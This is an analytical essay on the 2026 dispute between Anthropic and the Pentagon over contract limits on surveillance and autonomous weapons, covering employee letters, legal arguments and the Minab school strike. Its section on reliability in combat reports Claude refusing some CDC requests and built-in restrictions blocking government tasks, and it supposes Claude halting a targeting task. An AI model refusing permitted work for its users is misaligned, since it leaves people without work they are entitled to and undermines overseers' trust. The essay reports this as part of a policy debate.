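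So the letter's theory depends on how much a company could gain by undercutting Anthropic. The gain was considerable. Just Security lists large, stable contracts, political goodwill and the privileged place on classified systems that Anthropic stood to lose. It also argues that the company would lose credibility on safety from then on, and would risk lasting damage to its reputation if the military misused its model. If so, the true reward in the example is closer to 3 than to 5.

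Employees can make accepting the Pentagon's terms less rewarding, whatever competitors do, because a company that accepts may lose researchers it cannot easily replace. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that at least one senior OpenAI employee resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. The letter may therefore have influenced executives more as a warning about their own staff than as information about competitors.

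The open letter was limited as information because engineers do not decide on Pentagon contracts, although the organisers verified that signatories worked at the two companies. The people who do decide have reason to mislead. In the first version of the example, a company that plans to accept gets 3 instead of 1 if its rival refuses, so it will promise to refuse whatever it intends. On February 27 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to an internal memo described in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. OpenAI announced its own agreement that night, and whether it kept those lines is disputed.

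Coordination is harder still with more than two suppliers. If a company needs all three of its rivals to refuse and thinks they decide independently, each must be about 93 per cent likely to refuse for the chance that all three do so to reach 80 per cent. xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms before the deadline. Just Security conceded that it might be too late for xAI but argued that Google and OpenAI could still hold out together. This assumes that the Pentagon would not be satisfied with xAI's model alone.

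When a company can gain too much by abandoning a shared position, companies need a rule that binds all of them. AI labs reached the same conclusion about slowing AI development a few months later. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they wanted neutral, government-backed guidance, because a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. In the Pentagon dispute, the executive branch was making the demand, so a binding rule would have to come from Congress or the courts.

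### A common enemy and a common programme

Critics can object that the coalition agreed only on what it opposed, and its own documents support this objection. The founders and investors wrote that after a failed negotiation "the normal course is to part ways and work with a competitor". The employees, in their open letter, asked the competitors to refuse. Even the Google and OpenAI staff, in a brief summarised in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*, faulted the Pentagon for not simply cancelling the contract and finding another AI company. If the Pentagon had done so, it would not have punished Anthropic, but it could still have obtained an unrestricted model from another company.

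Although the two limits seemed simple, groups also described them differently. Protect Democracy's version of the weapons limit covers "currently available AI systems", so it could permit better systems later. The workers' coalition described the limit as a ban on any AI-powered weapon that can kill without human oversight. On surveillance, Protect Democracy wrote about American civilians, while the coalition was also concerned about communities abroad. The coalition also demanded transparency about contracts with immigration and border agencies. Bloomberg reported that Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of more than 270 groups that want regulation of autonomous weapons, called Anthropic's standards "a bare minimum of responsible conduct, not cause for celebration".

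Some critics distrust Anthropic, the company at the centre of the coalition. Jack Poulson, a journalist who had resigned from Google in protest, told The American Conservative that he suspected a calculated marketing strategy aimed at Silicon Valley liberals. An alliance can exist despite this distrust, because a group can support a safeguard without trusting the company that proposed it. But if Poulson is right, Anthropic has little reason to stay in the coalition once its partners ask for something that would cost it business.

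Supporters of this view can reply that allies need to agree only on the safeguard they are defending, and that on surveillance they all wanted Congress to act. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology supported Anthropic in court while calling for "a lasting legislative solution". They already had a bill in mind, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The workers' coalition also called for federal legislation. EFF was glad that a chief executive had done the right thing but did not consider this a "sustainable or reliable" basis for people's rights. It quoted Amodei as agreeing that the matter was "Congress's job".

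Amodei's example in that interview was the government's purchase of bulk data on Americans. By his account, a phrase about analysing such data was also the last obstacle in the contract talks. The company's contract demand, the civil-liberties groups' brief and an existing bill all concerned this practice, so the company and the groups had more in common than a dislike of Hegseth. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready before the event. It had also failed before, as EFF notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill to close the loophole in 2024 and the Senate stopped it.

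Employees kept organising after the blacklisting, although their aims moved away from Anthropic's. In April, hundreds of AI researchers at Google asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). In May, Google DeepMind staff in the UK voted to unionise to oppose the company's supply of AI for military use, as Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* reported. Anthropic could not join these campaigns, because it had done classified work since 2024 and went to court partly so it could continue.

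The partners disagree most about weapons. Amodei's main objection, that current models are too unreliable, would weaken as the models improved. But a more reliable weapon would still be unacceptable to campaigners who oppose letting any machine decide to kill.

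## The view that elected government should set the limits

Anthropic's defenders disagreed among themselves about weapons, but most took for granted that a company may write limits on the use of its AI into a military contract. The Pentagon's leaders reject that, as do some defence executives and conservative commentators. Their four arguments concern democratic authority, existing law, reliability in combat and the burden of following many suppliers' rules. A reader can accept one without the others, and justifying the blacklisting of Anthropic takes a further argument.

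### A private company's lack of a mandate

Emil Michael told reporters in February that it was undemocratic for a company to impose policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies issue regulations and people comply, he said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He argued that a company that adds its own limits takes over a decision that belongs to those institutions. Hegseth made the same point about command, telling Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms of operational decisions or object to individual uses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). A commentator in The Washington Times (2026) described the dispute as one over "who should decide the ethics of war and peace".

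The argument applies whatever one thinks of Anthropic's two limits. Voters can remove a president and Congress can summon a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If suppliers may restrict how the military uses their products, another company could forbid the military to use its model to defend an ally the company dislikes, and many who applauded Anthropic would object.

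Supporters differ on how much a company may refuse. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, quotes Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, as saying that anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond the law in choosing whom to work with wants a "corporatocracy". Joel Thayer is a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only amicus brief on the government's side in the Washington case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, takes a narrower view. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer's position is easier to defend, because Luckey's seems to leave a defence company no room to refuse a sale on principle.

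Critics reply that a limit on one product does not decide how the country fights, because the military can buy another. Tech Policy Press described the dispute as a procurement disagreement in which the military decides what to buy and companies decide what to sell. The critics' argument was weaker in February, when the military had no ready substitute for Claude in its most sensitive work, but it grew stronger as competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms.

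Other suppliers also set terms. Software makers restrict copying and modification, and equipment manufacturers often withhold the technical data the military needs to make its own repairs. The Pentagon's supporters can answer that these terms protect revenue and do not rule out any type of mission. Anthropic's limit on weapons is perhaps closer to a manufacturer's warning that an aircraft is unsafe above a certain load. But an air force may decide to accept that risk in an emergency, while Anthropic wanted a limit that the military could not override.

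Michael also attributed to Congress a choice it had not made. When he spoke, the rules Congress had written specifically for autonomous weapons were reporting requirements, and the detailed limits came from the department itself. An "any lawful use" term therefore leaves much of the decision to executive officials. They answer to an elected president, which gives them a better claim to decide than a company's chief executive has.

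The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused Anthropic's supporters of inconsistency, writing that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who quotes the remark and has called for more oversight of AI development for years, rejects the charge. A person can want public rules that bind every developer and still object when an official orders one developer to remove its safeguards.

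### Existing law and policy

The Pentagon also argued that the limits were unnecessary because law and policy already barred both uses. Michael said that the country had "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and that the department had regulated autonomy for years. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, he said the department had offered to acknowledge those rules in writing and had invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board, but it would not write the company's prohibitions into the contract. He said that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing", and that "that's on us" if the military used the technology unlawfully.

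If both uses were already off limits, though, the military would have given up very little by repeating the ban. Michael said the department had to prepare for what China was doing and would never promise a company in writing that it would not defend itself. That is a reason to keep options open on weapons, but it is harder to see how it applies to mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had also treated the two uses differently. In a statement quoted by The Indiana Lawyer's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways*, he called mass surveillance of Americans "illegal", but said only that the department did not "want" to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. A week later, Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, would have about 90 seconds to destroy a hypersonic missile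 from orbit and could not wait for a person. He also said he needed "a reliable, steady partner" to work with him on autonomy, as The Republic reported.

Michael's plans show why critics distrust limits that the officials bound by them can rewrite, such as Directive 3000.09. Defenders of the Pentagon would say that policy should work this way, because a government has to be able to change its rules when it learns something about its enemies. Both points are sound, but they leave open whether a limit on killing without a human decision should be as easy to change as other military policy.

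On surveillance, Michael accused AI companies of a double standard because they buy databases and scrape the internet "at mass scale" but did not want the department to use such data. The comparison omits that a government, unlike an AI company, can arrest or deport the people it profiles. Michael also said that domestic surveillance was not the department's business. There is disagreement about how far current law forbids it. Amodei told CBS News that he had no evidence the military had yet run into either limit.

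### Reliability in combat

The operational argument would apply even if Anthropic's limits were wise and the law had many gaps. Armed forces plan around equipment they expect to work, and a supplier that may object during a battle adds a risk. Parnell said that unrestricted access would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". Thayer argues that a vendor creates this danger, even without intending sabotage, if it can withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it. His colleague O'Neill (2026) says in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply chain concerns.

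Michael said he grew more alarmed after the capture of Nicolás Maduro. He told Pirate Wires that a senior Palantir executive, worried about future operations, had reported Anthropic's questions about the raid to the Pentagon. Michael took the questions to imply that Anthropic might withdraw its software, or add a guardrail to stop an operation, if it disliked how the military used Claude. Anthropic called that account false and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

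A hypothetical case helps separate the possible failures. Suppose a contractor has built Claude into a planning system on a classified network. The model reads intelligence reports and sensor data and ranks possible missile launchers, and an officer approves each strike. This is close to actual practice, since Fortune (2026) reported that the military was using Claude in the war on Iran while AI helped identify potential targets. On the third night of the war, launchers appear faster than officers can review them, and the commander lets the system assign weapons without an officer's approval. The contractor tells Anthropic, which replies that the contract forbids this.

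The software keeps working at that moment. Evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. The commander can continue, and the department may have to answer for a breach of contract later. If the model ran on the supplier's own servers, the supplier could cut off access.

Anthropic's remedies are slow. It can complain, claim a breach, refuse to provide the next version of the model or go to court. A judge would be unlikely to order a commander to stop during a battle. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the blacklisting in April, it stressed that it was reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

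The contractor is in a more difficult position. According to the federal district court for the Northern District of California, the companies that supplied Claude to the department through their platforms had themselves agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A contractor that also needs Claude for its civilian customers might tell its engineers to stop supporting the disputed use, which could harm the operation even if nobody touched the model. This danger is more realistic than remote sabotage, and it comes from the contract the Pentagon wanted to change.

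The military could not solve the problem by quickly replacing Claude. Fortune (2026) noted that if Palantir lost the model, it would have to rebuild its platform around alternatives in the middle of a contract. The department also could not train a new version of Claude itself. If the supplier withheld a better version, an enemy might learn over several months to deceive the old one.

Claude could also refuse a task on its own. Anthropic trains it to follow a set of principles, and the D.C. Circuit noted that built-in restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. In 2025, the commercial version turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The Internet Governance Project considers the blacklisting unnecessary and excessively punitive, but it cites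 that episode as a legitimate reason to worry. In the invented case, Claude might stop ranking targets if its instructions made clear that no person would review them, and the commander would have no time to find out why.

An "all lawful uses" clause would not prevent such a refusal, because it changes what the military may ask of a model but has no effect on how the model responds. Competitors also train their models to refuse some requests, so the department needs realistic tests and a substitute ready whichever company it chooses. A narrower remedy for the contractual danger would be for the supplier to agree to keep supporting the system until an operation ends and pursue its complaint afterwards. The reliability argument is therefore a good reason to settle in advance what happens in a dispute, but a weaker reason to abolish every limit.

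### Many suppliers, many rules

Luckey's main practical objection is that a "patchwork" results if every supplier sets its own conditions. Officers must then check each operation, plan and tool against several companies' limits, he said in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). The problem is worse when one system combines several companies' models. If it uses models from three companies, it may do only what all three permit, so the most cautious supplier sets the limit for the whole system.

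Michael said Anthropic's contract contained 25 pages of prohibitions, including one on planning missile and bomb attacks. He told Pirate Wires that it was a contract for an insurance company. He and Anthropic then worked through hypothetical emergencies, and the company agreed to an exception for using a defensive laser against a swarm of drones. Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted a phone call for each further exception, which the company called "patently false". He concluded that he could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people would need. SecurityWeek reports that this was when the Pentagon began to insist on "all lawful use" from every supplier.

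The complaint about 25 pages of restrictions was reasonable, but by January Anthropic had given up most of them, and the two remaining prohibitions are much easier to remember. A contract could also have set out exceptions by category, so that they didn't have to be negotiated one emergency at a time. Directive 3000.09 already does this by exempting certain defences of bases and ships from senior review.

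A patchwork of supplier limits is also a reason for having a single rule, whatever that rule says. Congress could end the confusion by forbidding both uses for every supplier, as effectively as the Pentagon could by removing every supplier's limits. Luckey conceded that somebody negotiating more tactfully "probably could have gotten something equivalent to those policies." If so, the department could have accepted some variation between contracts, and the dispute was partly about how the negotiation was conducted.

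### Choosing another supplier and penalising a refusal

All four arguments support the modest claim that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, which many critics of the blacklisting accept. Judge Lin, who ruled against the government, wrote that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic and the DoW*, considers it perfectly legitimate to end a contract over its terms. He quotes an exchange that shows how this differs from blacklisting. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote that the military could not trust a system that a company could switch off at any moment, and Timothy B. Lee replied, "OK, so don't renew their contract."

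The Pentagon can also reasonably keep Claude out of military systems that other companies build for it. If officers doubt that a model will work in a targeting system, that doubt applies whether the department or Palantir bought the model. Even the Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which supported Anthropic, acknowledged that Congress had given the department substantial power over supply chain risks.

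The strong claim is that the government may penalise a company for refusing. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic covered even work unrelated to defence. The four arguments do not justify a ban this broad, because such work gives the company no veto over military operations and stopping it does not make weapons more reliable.

Defenders of the blacklisting need a fifth argument, about deterrence. A supplier that becomes hard to replace can demand concessions, and other suppliers may try the same if the worst they risk is losing a contract. O'Neill objects to a company that markets itself as indispensable and then claims the right to decide when the country may use its technology. Luckey backed the blacklisting and said he would have been more forceful.

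The contract's history does not fit this argument well, because the Pentagon asked to change terms it had already accepted. Michael blamed Biden administration officials for being "asleep at the wheel" when they signed the first agreements, but the Trump administration awarded the July 2025 contract with both limits in force.

The government's conduct after the blacklisting also looked more like punishment than protection. Michael said the department would make exceptions to the six-month deadline if it needed Claude for a sensitive operation, and Axios reported that the military was still keeping to Anthropic's terms. The planned six months of continued use suggests that an orderly change of supplier would have met the military's needs. Just Security also took it as a sign that the supply chain risk was not genuine, which goes a little too far, because a military may have to rely on a supplier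 it distrusts until it finds another.

Federal judges have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the September ruling for the Pentagon lets officials treat openly negotiated licence terms as a security risk. A company that fears this can accept whatever the department asks or stay out of defence work. Michael said in February that he wanted Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google all to succeed, but penalties that drive suppliers away would leave him with fewer to choose from.

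## The view that company limits fall short of the public interest

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over which of them should decide how the military uses Claude. Critics, including human-rights organisations, scholars of AI governance and workers at large technology companies, object that the two were settling the question in private, on behalf of people who had no part in the talks. These critics, some of whom opposed the blacklisting, consider Anthropic's two limits a poor substitute for public rules.

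Brianna Rosen argues in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the United States lacked clear rules for military AI long before this administration, and that companies tried to make up for this with usage policies. Rosen, who directs a programme on cyber and technology policy at Oxford University, disputes the usual description of the episode as a clash between ethics and national security. She expects the gaps in the rules to outlast the controversy.

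### What the two red lines leave open

Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects only people in the United States. According to Rosen, neither its agreement with the Pentagon nor OpenAI's prohibits the mass surveillance of foreigners, which has troubled American allies since Edward Snowden revealed the reach of US intelligence collection. A system that profiled every resident of a foreign city from intercepted phone data would therefore not violate Anthropic's limit. Anthropic has a practical reason for excluding people abroad, since its customers include intelligence agencies whose job is to watch them. But the harm to someone wrongly profiled does not depend on nationality, and the workers' coalition that wrote to Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not distinguish between Americans and foreigners.

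Amodei defends the limit on weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, so it could end once somebody judges the models good enough. That judgment includes deciding how many mistakes are acceptable. *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that US forces had hit 13,000 targets in Iran by April 6. If autonomous weapons had chosen all of them with an error rate of one per cent, 130 would have been wrong. Engineers can measure an error rate, but a public authority should decide whether 130 mistaken attacks are tolerable. Under a contract, a company and a department can decide this between themselves.

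The same limit allows software to find a target, rank it and suggest a weapon, so long as a person approves the strike. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven platform in that war to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Rosen writes that law and policy have not sufficiently dealt with the harm such software may do to civilians.

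### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the day after the blacklisting and the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* cites the Iranian authorities' toll of 156 dead, including more than 120 children. Amnesty could not corroborate that toll because Iran had shut down the internet and Amnesty's researchers had no access to the site. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and there is still no final count, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

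On March 7, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war crimes investigation. In May, the admiral in charge of US Central Command told a House committee that the attack on the school "correlated" with a US strike. But President Trump said in late June, "I don't think it was us" (95.5 WSB, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*). In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the attack and that it was a war crime. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that US forces had not done "everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The White House dismissed the findings. By late October, the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry.

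Outdated information seems to have been the main cause of the strike on the school. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US records still listed it as a military site, although satellite images show that walls and separate gates divided it from the compound by 2016. One analyst noticed the change in 2019 but logged it in a system that was not connected to the main database, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Staff cuts had also reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

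Accounts of AI's role in the strike differ. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, said Maven had recommended the school as a target. They said some staff trusted its recommendations too much and expected it to flag stale intelligence, which it did not do. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead. CNN's sources, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said the military had ignored repeated warnings in its target-development platform to check old intelligence. This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's account, unless the two describe different software. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data. Maven draws on several AI tools, and nobody has established whether Claude contributed to this strike.

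Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei about the strike in an interview published on June 10. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said that Anthropic does not know exactly how the military used its models either. But he said that the use had not violated the company's policies, because "a human makes the final decision". He thought the military had obeyed that principle, and he cited the strike as an example of why it matters.

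The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) finds the two statements hard to reconcile, since someone who does not know how the military used a model cannot know whether it obeyed a rule about that use. The objection is fair, but Amodei had said only that he thought the military had obeyed the rule, and later evidence supports him. Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If they are right, the military kept to the company's limit and still killed more than 100 children, which makes the case harder for Anthropic to answer.

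Human approval protects civilians only if the person has enough time and information to reject a strike. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Ten officers sharing the approvals around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each. That estimate is rough, because planners may have vetted many targets well before the war. But Maven had cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told Bloomberg that approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the former director of Project Maven, worries that officers will use the time saved to make more decisions rather than better ones. But more time alone would not have saved the school. As Semafor points out, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was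 a military target.

Chang also asked whether Amodei was comfortable with Claude helping the military to kill people faster. Amodei replied that a stronger military deters war, and that "you basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers". Hegseth had used much the same argument about military decisions against the two red lines. In an interview after the blacklisting, quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei similarly described Anthropic as "very lean forward" on defence. The company and the Pentagon hardly disagreed on matters outside the red lines.

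Stricter terms from suppliers might not have prevented the strike. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares it with two earlier US attacks in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one on misidentified people in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The military can make such errors without a language model. The laws of war already required it to verify the target, so critics who want public rules also need institutions that enforce them. Amnesty asks for an investigation, with published results, into how AI may have affected the intelligence, the choice of target and the precautions. No supplier could have conducted that investigation, especially one that cannot see how its model is used.

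### The weaknesses of a limit in a private contract

Rosen argues that contracts cannot replace "governance frameworks" that keep pace with AI in war. Part of the problem is secrecy. OpenAI had not released its contract when she wrote, and it had negotiated the safeguards with the Pentagon quickly, in private and without oversight by Congress. The public knows more about Anthropic's terms largely because the deal collapsed and the company went to court. If Anthropic and the Pentagon had settled on March 4, when Emil Michael thought they were very close, the public might never have learned the terms.

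The parties can also renegotiate the limits. The Pentagon reopened terms it had accepted months earlier, and Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions. According to Michael, the contract had once ruled out planning missile and bomb attacks, yet in June Amodei defended Claude's role in a bombing campaign. Nobody outside the talks had a chance to contest that change, whatever its merits.

People affected by a contract usually cannot enforce it. A family in Minab could not sue over a breach of Anthropic's terms, and neither could an American whose location data an agency had bought. Even allied governments have little say. Rosen notes that Anthropic's models reach the UK Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir, so a dispute in Washington could disrupt British systems.

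The Pentagon's preferred wording, "any lawful use", has a similar weakness, because a supplier that cannot see the military's work would not know if the term had been breached. If the UN mission is right, the strike on the school was unlawful, and using any company's model to plan it would have breached even that term.

A private limit also depends on the company's willingness to lose business over it. In *The Circuit*'s extended interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that a company whose business model conflicts with its values will either betray them or become irrelevant. He said that selling mainly to businesses "largely aligns with our values", partly because such customers care about trust, but acknowledged that conflicts sometimes arise. They are likely in defence work, where the limit on domestic surveillance restrains a paying customer and protects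 people who may pay Anthropic nothing.

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon contract in early 2026, because by Amodei's account its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter. A struggling company might have signed. Amodei gave examples of costlier choices, such as cutting off access to Anthropic's models in China, which lost the company several hundred million dollars when that was a significant share of its revenue. These choices suggest that Anthropic will sometimes act against its commercial interest, but the public cannot require it to.

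### Reputation and recruitment

Some critics suspect that the refusal was good for business. Jack Poulson puts it most bluntly, calling the refusal a marketing strategy. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* contrasts Anthropic's "seemingly principled stand" with Claude's use in the attack on Iran. A public refusal could also help with hiring, because AI companies compete for the same researchers, and hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter backing the two limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the day of the deadline that Amodei's position had won support.

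These benefits do not prove that Anthropic acted out of self-interest, and it also risked losing a lot of revenue. Even a limit adopted for selfish reasons can be useful. A company that has won staff and customers by refusing risks losing them if it backs down, so concern for its reputation may lead it to keep its word. But this works only for limits its admirers care about. Anthropic gained little credit for protecting people abroad from surveillance, because it had not promised to.

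### The reply in favour of narrow limits

Defenders of the two red lines can answer that such different groups could support them only because the limits were narrow. A demand to stop using AI in targeting would have lost many of these allies, starting with Anthropic. But a minimum chosen to hold a coalition together could become the standard for everyone. If Congress wrote only the two red lines into law, the military could still use AI as it reportedly did before the Minab strike.

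A refusal may also give legislators time to act. The workers' coalition made a similar case for its own campaign, writing that it was acting "in the absence of federal oversight", HRD reported. The amount of time depends on the available alternatives, and the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude.

The publicity may have mattered more than the delay. Despite her criticism, Rosen writes that the dispute has made the gap in governance "impossible to ignore". If Anthropic had quietly signed, far fewer people would have heard that the government can buy bulk data about Americans. But the dispute drew attention to the two uses on which the parties disagreed, rather than to targeting, on which they agreed.

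The Minab strike drew attention to that use, and in one respect it fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the blacklisting does, because the harm was visible and had already happened. It is less clear that the strike meets the condition that officials and the public learn of an event at the same time. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, and the Pentagon then withheld its findings. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress nevertheless wrote to Hegseth about the strike, asking what role AI was playing in selecting targets.

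## Who took Anthropic's side, and on what grounds

The blacklisting gave people a reason to take Anthropic's side even if they had no view on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Whether the dispute caused a realignment therefore depends on what the company's supporters endorsed, as well as how many there were.

### The letter from Google and OpenAI employees

The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" gathered signatures quickly. Axios counted more than 200 on the evening before the Pentagon's deadline, and Engadget more than 450 the next day. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), a blog post with a screenshot of the letter's page, gives separate February 28 totals for Google and OpenAI. Nolan reported nearly 900 signatures by March 10.

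| Date in 2026 | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, 5:30 p.m. Pacific time | more than 160 | more than 40 | more than 200 |
| February 27 | almost 400 | the rest | more than 450 |
| February 28 | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| March 10 | no breakdown | no breakdown | nearly 900 |

An undated later article, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, puts the total at almost a thousand.

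The timing of the signatures matters more than the final number. About half of those who had signed by March 10 had already done so when Engadget published its count. At that point the supply chain designation was still only a threat, and the government hadn't punished anyone. Some of these early signers may have been reacting to Hegseth's threats. But they signed a text that named both uses of AI, and in it they asked their own employers to turn down work. The letter is therefore better evidence of support for the safeguards themselves than most of what came after the blacklisting.

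More than 200 people signed between the February 27 and February 28 counts, but fewer than 250 signed over the next ten days, even though the formal designation and the lawsuits came during that time. The most willing people often sign a petition first, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that people were losing interest.

The signatories were a small share of both workforces. Axios put the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at fewer than 10,000. On the February 28 figures, about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's employees and at least 0.9 per cent of OpenAI's had signed. But Alphabet's total includes people who sell advertising or run data centres, whose work is not needed to supply the Pentagon with a model. As a hypothetical example, if all 573 Google signatories belonged to a research staff of 6,000, nearly one in ten of that staff would have signed.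 The published totals do not include job titles, so the share among the people who build the models is unknown.

About half of the signatories gave their names on February 27. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, let the rest sign anonymously. An anonymous signature from a verified employee is evidence of opinion, but a poor guide to what that person would do if the employer ignored the letter. The roughly 200 people who signed openly took a greater risk, because both companies were negotiating with the Pentagon.

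More than 100 people who work on AI at Google also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. They wanted Google to apply the same two limits to its own model, Gemini. Their letter had far fewer signatures than the public one, but all of them came from AI staff, and Dean had influence over Gemini. He had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, and on March 9 he joined a court filing on Anthropic's side in a personal capacity.

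### Unions and campaign groups

The workers' coalition at Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought together seven groups that usually work on different issues, including workplace protections, the environment and military contracts. They described their February 27 appeal as "our first statement together" in Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026). This is fairly direct evidence of a new alignment among workers' groups, though it did not include any company.

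Wilkins, in *Thems The Brakes*, describes the groups as representing more than 700,000 workers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That figure can overstate support because it counts the groups' members, not individual signatories, and a union can sign a statement on behalf of members who have never heard of the dispute. Many of those members probably work at other companies, because one of the seven groups, the Communications Workers of America, also organises telephone, airline and media workers.

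Some of the seven wanted much more than Anthropic did. The elected board of the Alphabet Workers Union (2026) declared the same day that tech workers were united in believing that "our employers should not be in the business of war", a business Anthropic was in itself. The board also urged anyone angered by the standoff to join the union. Research on suddenly imposed grievances would predict such an appeal, but the appeal does not show that anyone joined.

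A month later, on March 30, Congress was preparing to vote on renewing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Four of the seven groups, joined by others, asked Congress to stop agencies from buying data about Americans without a warrant, and to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. They did not mention Anthropic. By then they were campaigning for the safeguards as public rules, regardless of what happened to the company.

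### Executives, trade groups and former officers

People in business mostly defended Anthropic against retaliation. The founders, engineers and investors who signed *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress* objected only to that and did not mention either of the company's limits, so a founder who wanted the military to have autonomous weapons could have signed without contradiction. Hundreds had signed by March 2, according to AI News Hub's *Hundreds of Tech Workers Urge Pentagon, Congress* (2026). MeriTalk found people from OpenAI, Slack, IBM and Cursor among them, but they signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

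Trade groups that represent Google, Apple and other large companies wrote to President Trump in early March. They warned of "unintended consequences" if the government designated any American company a supply chain risk, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026).

A March 5 letter to the leaders of the congressional armed services committees went further than any of these. Its 35 signatories included former military officials, industry advocates and private-sector leaders, according to Washington Technology's *Private sector, former military leaders urge Congress intervene in Pentagon-Anthropic dispute* (2026). They endorsed both limits on legal grounds. They derived the weapons limit from the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. They based the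 surveillance limit on the Fourth Amendment and a human-rights treaty that binds the United States.

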